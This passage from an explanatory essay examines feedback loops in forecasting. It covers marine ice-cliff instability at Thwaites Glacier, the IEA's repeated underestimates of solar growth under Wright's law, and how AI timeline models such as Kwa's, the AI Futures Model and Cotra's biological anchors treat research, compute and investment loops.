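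A record that starts in 1992 also misses the first decades of retreat. Thwaites and its neighbour Pine Island began to retreat in the 1940s, probably after a long El Niño brought warmer water, as the glaciologist Eric Rignot explains in Eos' *Antarctic ice sheet has lost a Connecticut-sized amount of ice*. A model can match the last few decades because its starting state already includes the retreat.

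The cliff loop is fast, but it has not begun at most of Antarctica's thick glaciers because they still have ice shelves in front of them. A short hindcast can test only loops that are both fast and already running, and DeConto and colleagues gave this as their reason for turning to the distant past.

But part of the cliff rule can be tested now, because some tall cliffs already exist. Sun and Gudmundsson (2026), in *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, put the 2016 rule into a high-resolution model of the glaciers around Thwaites. The rule made slow-moving ice retreat where cliffs already exceed 80 m, but the real ice there isn't retreating.

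### Testing the links instead

If evidence from the past is inconclusive, researchers can test each link of the loop against the physics of ice. The first link is that cliffs of about 90 m collapse. *Marine ice cliff instability mitigated by slow removal of ice shelves* (2019) calculated that this requires the shelf to vanish in under an hour. If removal takes days or longer, the ice has time to flow instead of breaking, and a cliff can reach about 540 m. DeConto and colleagues replied that this height applies only to undamaged ice. Real glacier fronts are full of cracks, and when the 2019 study assumed flaws typical of damaged ice, cliffs could fracture at only 60 m. The reply is persuasive on this point, since hardly any cliffs much above 100 m exist today.

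In the next step of the loop, one collapse leaves a taller cliff. Crawford, Benn and colleagues (2021), in *Marine ice-cliff instability modeling shows mixed-mode ice-cliff failure*, simulated how ice bends and breaks, and used the results to derive a new rule relating a cliff's height to how fast it retreats. Under this rule, cliffs up to 135 m tall hold. Cliffs just above that height retreat slowly, at about 1 m a day, but the speed rises steeply with height and has no upper limit.

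Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, put this rule into three ice-sheet models. They used the fastest version of the rule, started from the glacier's 2015 state, and removed all the floating ice around Thwaites at once. They ran the models for 100 years with an unchanging climate and did not let the shelf regrow or the front advance. The front hardly moved.

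Two balancing loops held it there. First, the glacier's flow roughly doubled without the shelf, an increase of up to 3 km a year. A front retreats only if ice breaks off faster than new ice arrives, and breakage, at most 6 or 7 m a day, rarely outpaced the flow. Second, the faster flow stretched the ice and thinned it by 100 to 150 m a year near the front, which lowered the cliff.

Today's grounding line sits on a fairly shallow ridge, so this first experiment was a mild test of the glacier's stability. In the second, Morlighem and colleagues forced the grounding line back by 1 km a year for 50 years, into a basin more than 1,000 m deep, and then removed the shelf. This left large stretches of cliff taller than 135 m. In all three models, the glacier retreated slightly for a couple of years and then stopped. A runaway retreat would have required cliffs to break 25 times faster than the rule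 allows.

These conditions were severe for the shelf, but Crawford and colleagues themselves call the breakage rule conservative. It allows no breakage below 135 m, and the models left out ordinary iceberg calving. The second experiment also ran for only 20 years after the collapse, on the argument that a runaway would start immediately or not at all.

Observations soon cast doubt on the 135 m threshold. In the preprint *Empirical constraints on ice-cliff calving*, Needell, Walker and Bassis (2025) compiled 15,015 measurements of cliffs in Greenland and Antarctica, the tallest of which was 128 m. At four glaciers they could follow closely, cliffs of about 100 m calved at more than three times the speed DeConto and Pollard's rule predicts. Under Crawford's rule, cliffs would have to be nearly twice as tall to calve at the observed speeds. Even so, none of the glaciers went into runaway retreat.

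Their explanation makes the loop's condition easy to write down. If c is the speed at which ice breaks off, s the amount by which the ice thickens per kilometre inland, e the rate at which it stretches and H its thickness, then

yearly change in thickness at the front = cs − eH

The first term is the positive loop and the second is the balancing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ice 1,000 m thick stretches by 10% a year and its front breaks back 3 km a year. If the ice thickens by 20 m per kilometre inland, the front loses 100 m of thickness a year and gains only 60 m, so the cliff shrinks. If the ice thickens by 50 m per kilometre, the front gains 150 m a year and the cliff grows. A rule based only on cliff height will therefore err in both directions. Needell and colleagues found that the tallest cliffs in their study were stretching strongly and had only slightly thicker ice behind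 them.

Sun and Gudmundsson's model behaved the same way. After they removed the shelves, tall fronts on fast glaciers retreated at first, even under the 2016 rule, but the retreat soon reversed as the ice deformed and the cliffs sank. They also found that results became reliable only with a mesh finer than 2 km. DeConto and Pollard had used 10 km. The 2021 model mostly did too, although its builders reported that a 1 km run over West Antarctica gave similar results.

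By 2026, the evidence was against runaway cliff collapse at Thwaites this century. The studies are not fully independent, because Jeremy Bassis co-wrote three of them and Hilmar Gudmundsson two. But they used different methods, and the same balancing loop appeared in both the models and the measurements.

### What the failed version leaves open

Morlighem and colleagues tested one cliff rule on one group of glaciers over a limited time. A failure in that test doesn't exclude a version with faster breakage, a later start or a steeper bed. The factor-of-25 margin can't be compared directly with the speeds Needell and colleagues observed, because it multiplies a rule that gives zero breakage for cliffs below 135 m, and they saw ice breaking quickly at those heights. They also warn that cliffs of 100 m could form elsewhere with much thicker ice just behind them.

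A proponent can no longer keep the forecast of a metre by 2100 while switching to an untested version of the loop. Each new version needs its own condition for runaway retreat and its own date for when that condition would be met. For example, a version in which Thwaites becomes vulnerable after 2100 has no bearing on a forecast for 2080. The IPCC's 2021 assessment kept the cliff loop out of its main projections and gave it a separate high-end case.

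Even if the cliff loop is rejected, the standard models may still underestimate sea-level rise. *Sea-level contribution from Thwaites Glacier doubles in an observation-constrained ice-sheet model* matched its model to past observations and got projections in the upper half of the usual range without cliff collapse. Most models also leave out the gradual weakening of ice shelves by fractures. ICCI's *Fractures in West Antarctic Ice Shelves Could Increase Future Sea-level Rise* (2026) summarises a study in which this process raised the sea-level contribution from the region around Thwaites by up to 4.5 times by 2300.

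Water beneath the ice may matter as much for the date of the tipping point. *Subglacial water amplifies Antarctic contributions to sea-level rise* compared several ways of modelling how this water helps glaciers slide. For the basin that feeds Thwaites and Pine Island, one gave a tipping point of about 2095, and two others gave 2185 and 2215.

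## Solar power and other technologies: reading the pattern of forecast errors

Ice-sheet models can be checked against only a few past warm periods. Solar forecasts offer many more checks, because the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year with projections for the coming decades. Solar power also has a well-known positive feedback loop. As factories make more panels, panels get cheaper, and people install more of them.

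### How output lowers cost

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production, proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls as a power of the number built, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer recount in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020). Wright's law is

C = C₁ · X^(−b)

Here C is the cost of a unit, X is cumulative output, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly cost falls. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the same formula to project the cost of magnets and lasers for fusion plants.

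The electric-car audit used a learning rate of 20%, which makes b about 0.32. At that rate, if solar panels cost $1 per watt when the world has made 100 gigawatts (GW) of them, they would cost $0.80 at 200 GW, $0.64 at 400 GW and about $0.48 at 1,000 GW.

Under the law, cost falls with each doubling of total capacity, however long the doubling takes. The world added 605 GW of solar in 2025 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026), which brought the total to about 2,800 GW (PV Tech, *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*). If additions stay at 605 GW a year, the next doubling will take 4.6 years and the one after that 9.3. A forecast of flat additions therefore implies that panels will get cheaper more slowly, unless something other than experience lowers their cost.

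A modeller can enter a cost for each future year or let the model calculate costs from output. Entering them works well as long as output grows roughly as expected. If sales grow faster, the real cost drops below the entered one, but buyers in the model still face the old price, so the model's sales fall further behind actual sales each year.

### Adoption that feeds itself

The loop can have a threshold. Suppose solar power costs $100 per megawatt-hour, its fossil competitor costs $60, and nobody buys solar without a subsidy until it costs the same. At a 20% learning rate, solar reaches $60 after 2.3 doublings, when cumulative output is 4.9 times its starting level. If the government ends the subsidy when cumulative output is 4 times its starting level, solar still costs $64 and sales collapse. With a slightly larger programme, solar falls below $60 and unsubsidised sales keep lowering the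 cost.

In *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions*, Lenton, Powell and colleagues (2025) call such a threshold a positive tipping point. They think Norway's electric-car market passed one around 2012 and that solar power has recently passed one worldwide. Falling cost is not the only loop, because buyers can also imitate their neighbours. Balancing loops can stop the process, for example when a growing subsidy bill leads the government to cut its support.

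Real buyers differ more than those in the example. A factory in a sunny country with expensive electricity switches to solar long before a household in Scotland does, so adoption that would otherwise jump at a sharp threshold can be spread over decades. The loop can still change a forecast a great deal without a visible tipping point.

### The IEA's solar projections

Each *Outlook* contains several scenarios, and for many years the main one assumed that governments would carry out their announced policies. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared that scenario's projections with actual installations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017) quotes his finding that every projection since 2002 showed the solar industry hardly growing, or even shrinking. Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV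 projections* that each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then held annual additions flat.

The 2016 edition had a special focus on renewable energy, but it still forecast that solar growth would level off immediately and then decline, as Mother Jones' *In 2002, the IEA Predicted Solar Was Going Nowhere* (2017) shows. The 2018 edition forecast that annual additions would fall to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), but by 2025 actual additions were nearly seven times that.

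The 2022 edition's main scenario had about 3,020 GW of solar installed by 2030, and the world had nearly that much by the end of 2025. Some of the gap arises because older projections counted the power a plant can send to the grid, while newer figures tend to count the rated power of its panels, which is higher. That difference is far too small to explain the 2018 error.

The IEA then raised its projections sharply. In the 2024 edition, solar generation quadruples by 2030 and becomes the largest source of electricity by 2033, as Evans and Viisainen report in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (2024). But the 2025 edition again projects flat annual additions, though at a higher level. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives averages of 540 to 650 GW a year in that edition's two scenarios.

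The latest edition, published in November 2026, projects that solar generation will rise from 2,723 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 9,381 TWh in 2035 if governments carry out their announced policies, or to 8,347 TWh under existing policies alone (Hindustan Times, *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*, 2026). Those are average increases of about 670 and 560 TWh a year, compared with an increase of 600 TWh in 2025. The IEA's separate five-year forecast follows a similar pattern. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports 3,600 GW of new capacity over 2026–2031, or 600 GW a year.

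This time the flat line could be right. The consultancy InfoLink also expects a plateau, at around 700 GW a year, according to Down To Earth's *Global energy storage additions to reach 1,500 GWh by 2035*. The trade body SolarPower Europe expects a fall in 2026, as PV Tech reports in *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025*. SolarPower Europe's count for 2025 is 10% higher than the IEA's, so small forecast errors may only reflect which count is used. Anyone who multiplies the new projections by the average past error assumes that grids and power markets can absorb solar as easily as before.

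### What the pattern of errors can show

If a model omits a positive feedback loop, its forecasts should be too low, with larger errors at longer horizons, and the errors should recur in editions published after the first misses. A single surprise, such as an unexpected subsidy in one large country, would throw off only the forecasts made before it. The solar record from 2002 to 2022 fits the pattern of a missing loop.

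Other faults produce the same pattern, however. A modeller might include Wright's law but use a learning rate of 10% when the true one is 20%, or cap growth every year out of caution. To narrow down the cause, the forecaster can rerun the old model with the actual values of its inputs, leaving its equations unchanged.

Suppose a model starts with additions of 100 GW a year. Outside demand grows by 10% a year, and the elasticity of additions to cost is −1.5. The modeller enters a cost that falls by 2% a year, but the real cost falls by 8%.

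| Years ahead | Original forecast (GW a year) | Actual additions | Rerun with actual costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 129 | 155 | 155 |
| 5 | 187 | 301 | 301 |
| 10 | 351 | 906 | 906 |

The forecast is 17% too low after two years and 61% too low after ten. The rerun removes the whole error, so the error came from the cost input. If higher output caused the extra fall in cost, the model omitted the feedback from output to cost.

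Now suppose that costs had fallen by only 2% a year but additions had still reached 906 GW. The rerun would give 351 GW again, and the fault would have to be inside the model. Perhaps buyers respond more strongly to price than the modeller assumed, or the model omits a feedback loop that doesn't involve cost, such as imitation.

In real cases, a wrong input and a fault inside the model often both contribute to the error. If costs fell by 5% a year, for example, the rerun would give 560 GW, and each would account for a factor of about 1.6.

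Even if the error vanishes in the rerun, costs may have fallen without a loop, because of research elsewhere, cheap raw materials or foreign subsidies. The next step is to replace the list of costs with Wright's law, estimate the learning rate only from data available when the modeller made the forecast, and run the model again. If additions then come close to 906 GW, including the loop could have improved the forecast at the time.

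All the inputs need correcting together, because errors in two of them can cancel out. If the modeller had also expected too much outside demand, correcting only the cost would make the forecast too high. Old AI forecasts can be rerun in the same way, with computing power as one of the inputs.

### Why the projections were too low

Critics have accused the IEA of favouring fossil fuels and nuclear power. According to DW, the IEA replies that the criticism rests on "a common misconception about the purpose of the Outlook", because the Outlook explores scenarios and doesn't make forecasts. A scenario limited to announced policies will be too low if governments keep adding support, and policy clearly matters. In 2025 the IEA lowered its renewables forecast mainly because the United States was ending tax incentives early, according to RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* (2025).

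But this defence can't explain the whole error. Even the *Outlook*'s most ambitious scenarios greatly underestimated solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). Companies that intended their numbers as forecasts also underestimated it. In 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to top out at 120–125 GW through 2024, but the industry installed about 135 GW in 2020. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* adds that BloombergNEF's highest 2019 forecast for 2021 was 157 GW, below the bottom of its later range for that year.

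A review of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, pv magazine reports. The large errors were in renewables, especially solar, so a general weakness at forecasting energy doesn't explain them either.

Some of the cost inputs were probably wrong. pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast inadequately low, includes serious errors, says NGO* (2015) reports the Energy Watch Group's complaint that solar had already reached the costs the IEA was assuming for 2025–2040. An article in the industry magazine PES claims that the *Outlook*'s solar costs for 2012 were two to three times market prices. Both critics favour renewables, but their claims are specific enough to check. If they are right, part of the error came from outdated starting prices, which adding Wright's law would not have corrected.

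Growth limits in the model may also have contributed to the errors. After each update of the starting point, additions in the main scenario flattened again, even though panels had become cheaper. A limit on how fast solar can grow would produce this pattern, as would an assumption that costs could not fall much further. Rerunning an old edition with actual costs would distinguish the two explanations, because a growth limit would keep additions low however cheap panels became.

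A growth limit can also represent a real balancing loop. According to pv magazine, the IEA's 2025 edition attributes the stall under existing policies largely to the difficulty of fitting more solar into power systems. Better grids and batteries could weaken that loop, so a fixed limit represents it poorly.

The role of Chinese industrial policy is harder to isolate. China accounted for 57% of the solar capacity added in 2025, according to SolarPower Europe. In 2024, the world's factories had the capacity to make nearly twice as many modules as they produced, according to SaurEnergy's *1700 GW of renewable projects stalled worldwide due to grid constraints*. More than 90% of major Chinese manufacturers reported net losses in 2026, according to Business Today's *India saved $100 billion on fossil fuel imports in last 15 years*.

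When companies sell at a loss, the price of a panel falls faster than the cost of making it. An analyst who treats the whole price drop as learning will overestimate the strength of the feedback loop, and prices could rise again when factories close, so manufacturers' costs are better evidence than prices. Still, China made few solar panels in the early 2000s, so its later expansion can't explain why the IEA's forecasts from those years already assumed hardly any growth.

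The low projections most likely had several causes: governments added policies, the starting costs were out of date, and costs or installations in the models responded too little to growth. The published projections don't show how much each cause contributed. Finding out would require rerunning the old editions with policies and costs changed separately, then together.

### Does output lower cost, or does low cost raise output?

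Cost and cumulative output can move together even if experience has no effect. If research elsewhere makes panels cheaper, people buy more of them, and a chart of cost against output looks like an experience curve. Lafond and colleagues use a model by Nordhaus, the economist behind DICE, to show how badly this can mislead. It adds a fall in cost that happens anyway, at a rate a per year:

C = C₁ · X^(−b) · e^(−at)

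Let ε be the percentage rise in demand when cost falls by 1%, and d the growth of demand from outside causes. If production grows steadily, its growth rate is

(aε + d) / (1 − bε)

This is the formula n/(1 − E) again, with the loop contributing bε to the total elasticity E.

In the example with the table, cost fell by 8% a year and additions grew by about 25%. An analyst comparing the two would find a learning rate of 23%, which is correct if experience caused the entire fall in cost. But if half the fall would have happened anyway, the true learning rate is only 12%, and bε drops from 0.57 to 0.28. Both cases produce the same history of cost and output.

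The versions do differ in the predicted effect of policy. A government programme that doubles cumulative output cuts the cost by 23% in one and by 12% in the other. Even the weaker loop has a large effect on the forecast. A model with no loop, but with the correct fall in cost from outside causes, would predict 485 GW per year after ten years instead of 906.

Adding a time trend to the analysis rarely solves the problem. Cumulative output usually grows so smoothly that its logarithm is nearly a straight line over time, so a statistical model can't separate its effect from the trend.

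American weapons production in the Second World War helps avoid this problem. The army ordered what it needed on the battlefield, so low cost was not the main reason for the rise in output. Production also surged and then slowed, which makes it possible to distinguish the effect of experience from the effect of time. At Ford, output of the M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling, as Wright's law predicts when cumulative output is still growing.

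Lafond and colleagues collected monthly labour data for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles. They also gathered early and late costs for 523 military products and price indices for ten categories of army contracts. They concluded that experience and the outside trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs, though with large differences between products.

This is good evidence that output lowers cost, but it doesn't show how. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of Liberty cargo ships that attributed most of the improvement to better equipment rather than workers' experience. Another study found that productivity at a Boeing bomber plant stopped rising when production slowed. Wartime contracts also gave companies little direct reward for cutting costs, whereas solar manufacturers compete on price, so the equal split may not apply to them. It is still a better starting assumption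 than attributing the whole fall in cost to experience.

### Hindcasts and probabilities

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law and several competing formulas by applying them to old data and comparing their forecasts with later costs. According to their summary, which *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but "Moore's law is not far behind". Moore's law here means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of output.

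*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reached a similar result. Wright's law did only slightly better, and in most cases the two methods missed in the same direction by a similar amount. The near tie is to be expected, because if output grows by a steady 25% a year, a fixed fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output is also a fixed fall per year, and the two laws give the same curve. Their forecasts differ only when output growth changes, which is also when including the loop in the model matters most.

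The same paper proposes giving a range of future costs with probabilities. A simplified version shows why the range has to be wide. Suppose costs follow a steady trend plus random yearly shocks, each with a standard deviation σ, and the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes. The variance of the forecast error after τ years is

σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the estimated trend. With shocks of 10% a year and five past changes, the standard deviation after ten years is about 55% on a logarithmic scale. The cost could easily differ from the central forecast by a factor of 1.7 in either direction.

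In the solar example, the actual cost after ten years is 53% of what the modeller expected. That is only slightly more than one standard deviation below the central forecast, so one such miss would be weak evidence of a fault in the model. Repeated misses are stronger evidence, but ten annual editions of a forecast aren't ten independent tests, since most of them failed to predict the same years of growth.

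Way and colleagues (2022) used probabilistic forecasts based on Wright's law to compare fast and slow energy transitions, after testing the method on past costs. They found that a fast transition would probably be cheaper, because building more solar panels and batteries sooner would lower their cost sooner. Their hindcasts support the cost forecasts when production grows much as it did in the past. But the savings from going faster depend on how much of the learning rate is caused by output, which a hindcast can hardly measure. If output causes only half of it, a faster transition will save less than forecast.

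### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Nuclear power is the standard counterexample. American plants became more expensive to build as the industry expanded in the 1970s, and official forecasts from that decade for nuclear capacity in 2000 were several times too high. Adding a learning loop like the one used for solar would have made those forecasts even less accurate.

If the cost of a plant rises by 10% with each doubling of output, b is −0.14. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, the loop contributes about −0.21 to E, which makes it a balancing loop. Part of the rise in nuclear costs came from tighter safety rules, which is another reason not to treat b as a measure of experience alone.

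Lenton and colleagues cite research that found technologies with complex, customised designs get cheaper more slowly. A factory makes millions of nearly identical solar panels and can try a small change on the next batch. A nuclear plant takes years to build, often to a design altered for its site, so its builders have fewer chances to learn. This explanation is convincing, but it is easier to apply in hindsight, so a forecaster should classify a technology by its design before looking at its cost record.

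Collections of experience curves also tend to over-represent successes, because companies stop making products that stay too expensive and few people keep long records of them. Suppose learning rates across all new technologies average 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and only the better half last long enough to enter a database. The average in the database will be 18%. A forecaster who has no evidence about a particular new technology and applies that figure to it will assume a loop nearly twice as strong as the average for all new technologies.

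## AI forecasts: which research and compute loops they include

AI can help with the research that improves it, which is a more direct feedback loop than solar power has. There are also two slower loops, one through computer chips and one through money. Forecasting models differ in which of these loops they calculate and which they replace with a preset curve.

Most of these models measure progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI model multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If new methods let a developer reach the same capability with a third of the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The research loop raises algorithmic efficiency, and the other two mainly raise computing power.

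### The loops and their delays

In the research loop, an AI model writes and corrects the code for experiments, so researchers can test ideas sooner. Some of those ideas make training more efficient, and the next model is better at helping with research. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the small forecasting group AI Futures Project, adds a second route through "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. When the group published the model in December 2025, many AI researchers said that AI was already speeding up their work, but nobody knew by how much.

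This loop takes months. A better algorithm can go into the next training run, and a company's staff can use the new model before its public release. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training ended, and Grok 3 came out about one month after.

In the hardware loop, AI can make quick gains by rewriting programs to run faster on existing chips, since the new versions are useful as soon as they pass their tests. Claude Opus 5 did best in a recent comparison of AI models at this task on Huawei's Ascend chips. AI can also help design new chips, but this takes longer because factories then have to make them and data centres have to install them. AI Futures Project expects gains from hardware to come more slowly than gains from software, but thinks the hardware gains might matter within a year of AI being able to do all the coding.

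A commenter on AI Futures Project's forecast made the good objection that transistor density grew exponentially, and no faster, even though computers help engineers design chips. A total elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern as long as effort from outside the loop kept growing. The example is weaker evidence of what would happen if AI took over nearly all of the research, because computers took over only part of the chip designers' work.

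In the investment loop, better AI earns more revenue and attracts investors, and AI companies spend the money on chips, power and training data. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) puts the companies' combined yearly revenue at tens of billions of dollars, and the cost of a single large data centre at a similar amount. That revenue cannot pay for many data centres, so much of the construction depends on what investors expect AI to earn later. Investors can supply money before the revenue arrives, which shortens the delay in the loop. If AI disappoints them, they may invest less, and the loop can then run in reverse.

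Forecasters generally don't expect this loop to continue unchecked for long. In late 2025, AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, close to the output of the world economy. The group points out that every earlier technology sector that grew so fast eventually levelled off. It still gives the extrapolation some weight because AI could in principle do any kind of work.

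### What slows the loops down

AI research needs computers for experiments as well as code, so if AI makes coding a hundred times faster but a company can run only twice as many experiments, most of the extra speed is wasted. AI Futures Project therefore expects further gains in coding to matter less and less, and any very rapid acceleration to come from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment.

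The supply of computing power has limits too. Chip plants, electricity, investors' money and the pool of people worth hiring could all grow more slowly. High prices for chips and power encourage companies to build more chip and power plants, but that takes years.

Data may run short as well. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, guesses that modelling data separately would push the forecast dates somewhat later, at least if AI-generated text and tasks are a poor substitute for real data.

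Ideas also get harder to find, and more money helps with this only indirectly, by paying for more research on each remaining idea.

### Which loops each forecast includes

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa of METR, presents the newest and smallest of six forecasts worth comparing. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, covers the two oldest forecasts. AI Futures Project describes most of the others. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do almost everything people can.

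| Forecast | Main inputs from outside | What feeds back | Published central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors (2020) | Spending, chip prices, algorithmic progress | Nothing | AGI in 2053 |
| Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) | Compute needed for AGI | Software research, chip research, spending | AGI in 2043 |
| Epoch AI's GATE | Compute needed for AGI | Software research, chip research, the wider economy | AGI in 2034 |
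| Extrapolation of time horizons | A fixed doubling time | Nothing, beyond what past data include | Depends on the horizon chosen |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Computing power, human researchers | Coding, research taste | Superhuman coder in December 2031 |
| Kwa's model (February 2026) | Computing power, human researchers | Share of research tasks AI can do | 99% automation of AI research in late 2032 |

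The milestones differ, so the dates are only loosely comparable. The AI Futures Model's date includes a January 2026 correction that made it slightly later. Its authors prefer different settings, and Daniel Kokotajlo's settings give full automation of coding in about 2029.

Comparing Davidson's model with Cotra's, which it extended, gives the clearest published evidence of the effect of adding loops. According to Astral Codex Ten, the loops moved the forecast date from 2053 to 2043. AI Futures Project gives 2050 and 2040 for the same two forecasts, also ten years apart. Davidson changed other things too, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the loops.

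The loops have most of their effect late in Davidson's model. His central estimate was that AI able to do every job would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Alexander attributes to the early forecasts, effective compute would take just over seven years to increase that much, but Davidson expected it to take about three, according to an earlier essay on Astral Codex Ten.

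An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Forecasters can extend the past trend in time horizons without modeling research, but their forecasts will be wrong if the loops get stronger or growth in computing power slows.

The AI Futures Model starts from the same trend but doesn't have to assume a steady doubling time, because one parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. METR warns that this parameter alone could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. That range is wider than the effect of any loop in the table, although the parameter describes how a task's length relates to its difficulty and is not a feedback loop. With Kokotajlo's settings, making every doubling equally hard delays the date by five years, to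 2034.

Both of the newest models leave out the hardware and investment loops because computing power follows a preset curve. The curve can include the loops' expected effect, but in Kwa's model, computing power grows the same way whether AI automates research in 2029 or in 2040. Investment would probably rise if progress were fast and fall if it were slow, so leaving out the investment loop makes the range of forecast dates too narrow, even if the central date is right.

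Lifland used his judgement to adjust for the missing loops. The AI Futures Model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence follows full coding automation within three years. He raised this to 60%, partly because AI could by then be speeding up chip research, chip production and the economy. But he moved his median date for coding automation later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data.

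### Kwa's model, worked through

Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, so its loop is easy to isolate. Let S be algorithmic efficiency, L the amount of human research labour, C computing power and f the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The yearly improvement in S is

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

AI feeds back into research through the term 1 − f. If AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much labour into each remaining task. The model assumes that AI does its tasks so fast that people are always the bottleneck. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and computing power help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

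A second equation closes the loop:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = v · ln(CS / H)

CS is effective compute, and H is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. Automation approaches 100% at a rate set by v but never reaches it.

METR gives a range for each parameter, and the middle values put α at about 0.21 and f at 37.5% in January 2026. At that point each remaining task gets 1 / (1 − 0.375) = 1.6 times the labour it would get without AI. At 90% automation it gets 10 times as much, or 6.25 times the January figure. But research effort rises only by

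6.25^0.21 ≈ 1.5

At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 62.5 times as much labour as in January, and research effort is about 2.4 times as high. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. With ζ at about 0.69, one year of that growth multiplies research effort by 2.6^0.69 ≈ 1.9. Going from 37.5% to 90% automation therefore raises research effort by less than one year of growth in computing power does.

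With the middle values, AI becomes able to do 99% of the tasks in early 2033. This is close to METR's median, which is late 2032 in the summary and mid-2032 in a later passage. Switching off the research loop, by freezing AI's help with research at its January 2026 level, delays the early 2033 date by only about nine months with these values.

In Kwa's model, growth in computing power slows after 2029. If computing power instead kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the forecast date would be about eleven months earlier. The investment loop that the model omits could therefore matter as much as the research loop it includes.

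In most of the simulations, research effort grows between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. With the middle values, the growth of labour and computing power, which is an input to the model, raises research effort roughly 200-fold, and automation multiplies that by three.

The loop is weak partly because Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions, including that AI never does all the research and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others. Near full automation, 1 / (1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v, so the total elasticity is 1 − β + αv. This is about 0.42 with the middle value of each range and 0.93 with the most favourable values, so the model can't produce self-sustaining acceleration with any of these settings. That result isn't evidence that acceleration won't happen, because it follows from the model's assumptions.

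One choice in Kwa's equation pushes the date the other way, because it lets enough computing power make up for any shortage of labour. The AI Futures Model limits this substitution, so unlimited computing power wouldn't produce unlimited progress. Kwa thinks the difference matters little before 2035, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100.

METR reports that the date depends most on β and v, the parameters for how fast ideas run out and how fast extra capability turns into automation. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, delays the median only to 2034. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That conclusion is too confident for a model he built in about 15 hours, with parameters he describes as educated guesses. The model also assumes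 the growth in computing power that drives most of its forecast.

Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026, but considers this infeasible because AI automated very little research before 2025, and automation is the main effect he is modelling. Ice cliffs that have not yet begun to collapse pose the same problem. Old data can still test the rest of the equation. When f is close to zero, the equation predicts how fast algorithms should improve as labour and computing power grow. Comparing that prediction with old data could narrow the range for β, one of the two parameters that matter most.

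### A late forecast that wasn't missing a loop

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report estimated how much computing power it would take to train AGI, using comparisons such as the human brain, and when developers could afford it. Many forecasters now think her central date of 2053 is about twenty years too late. The obvious possible explanation is that her forecast left out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up research.

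In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes most of the forecast error to underestimated growth in effective compute. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions behind Davidson's model with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

The biggest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which grew by about 200% a year, whereas the forecasts assumed 30%. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet halved every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growth of 68% a year. She lowered that rate further because she expected progress on AGI to be slower. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on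 hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

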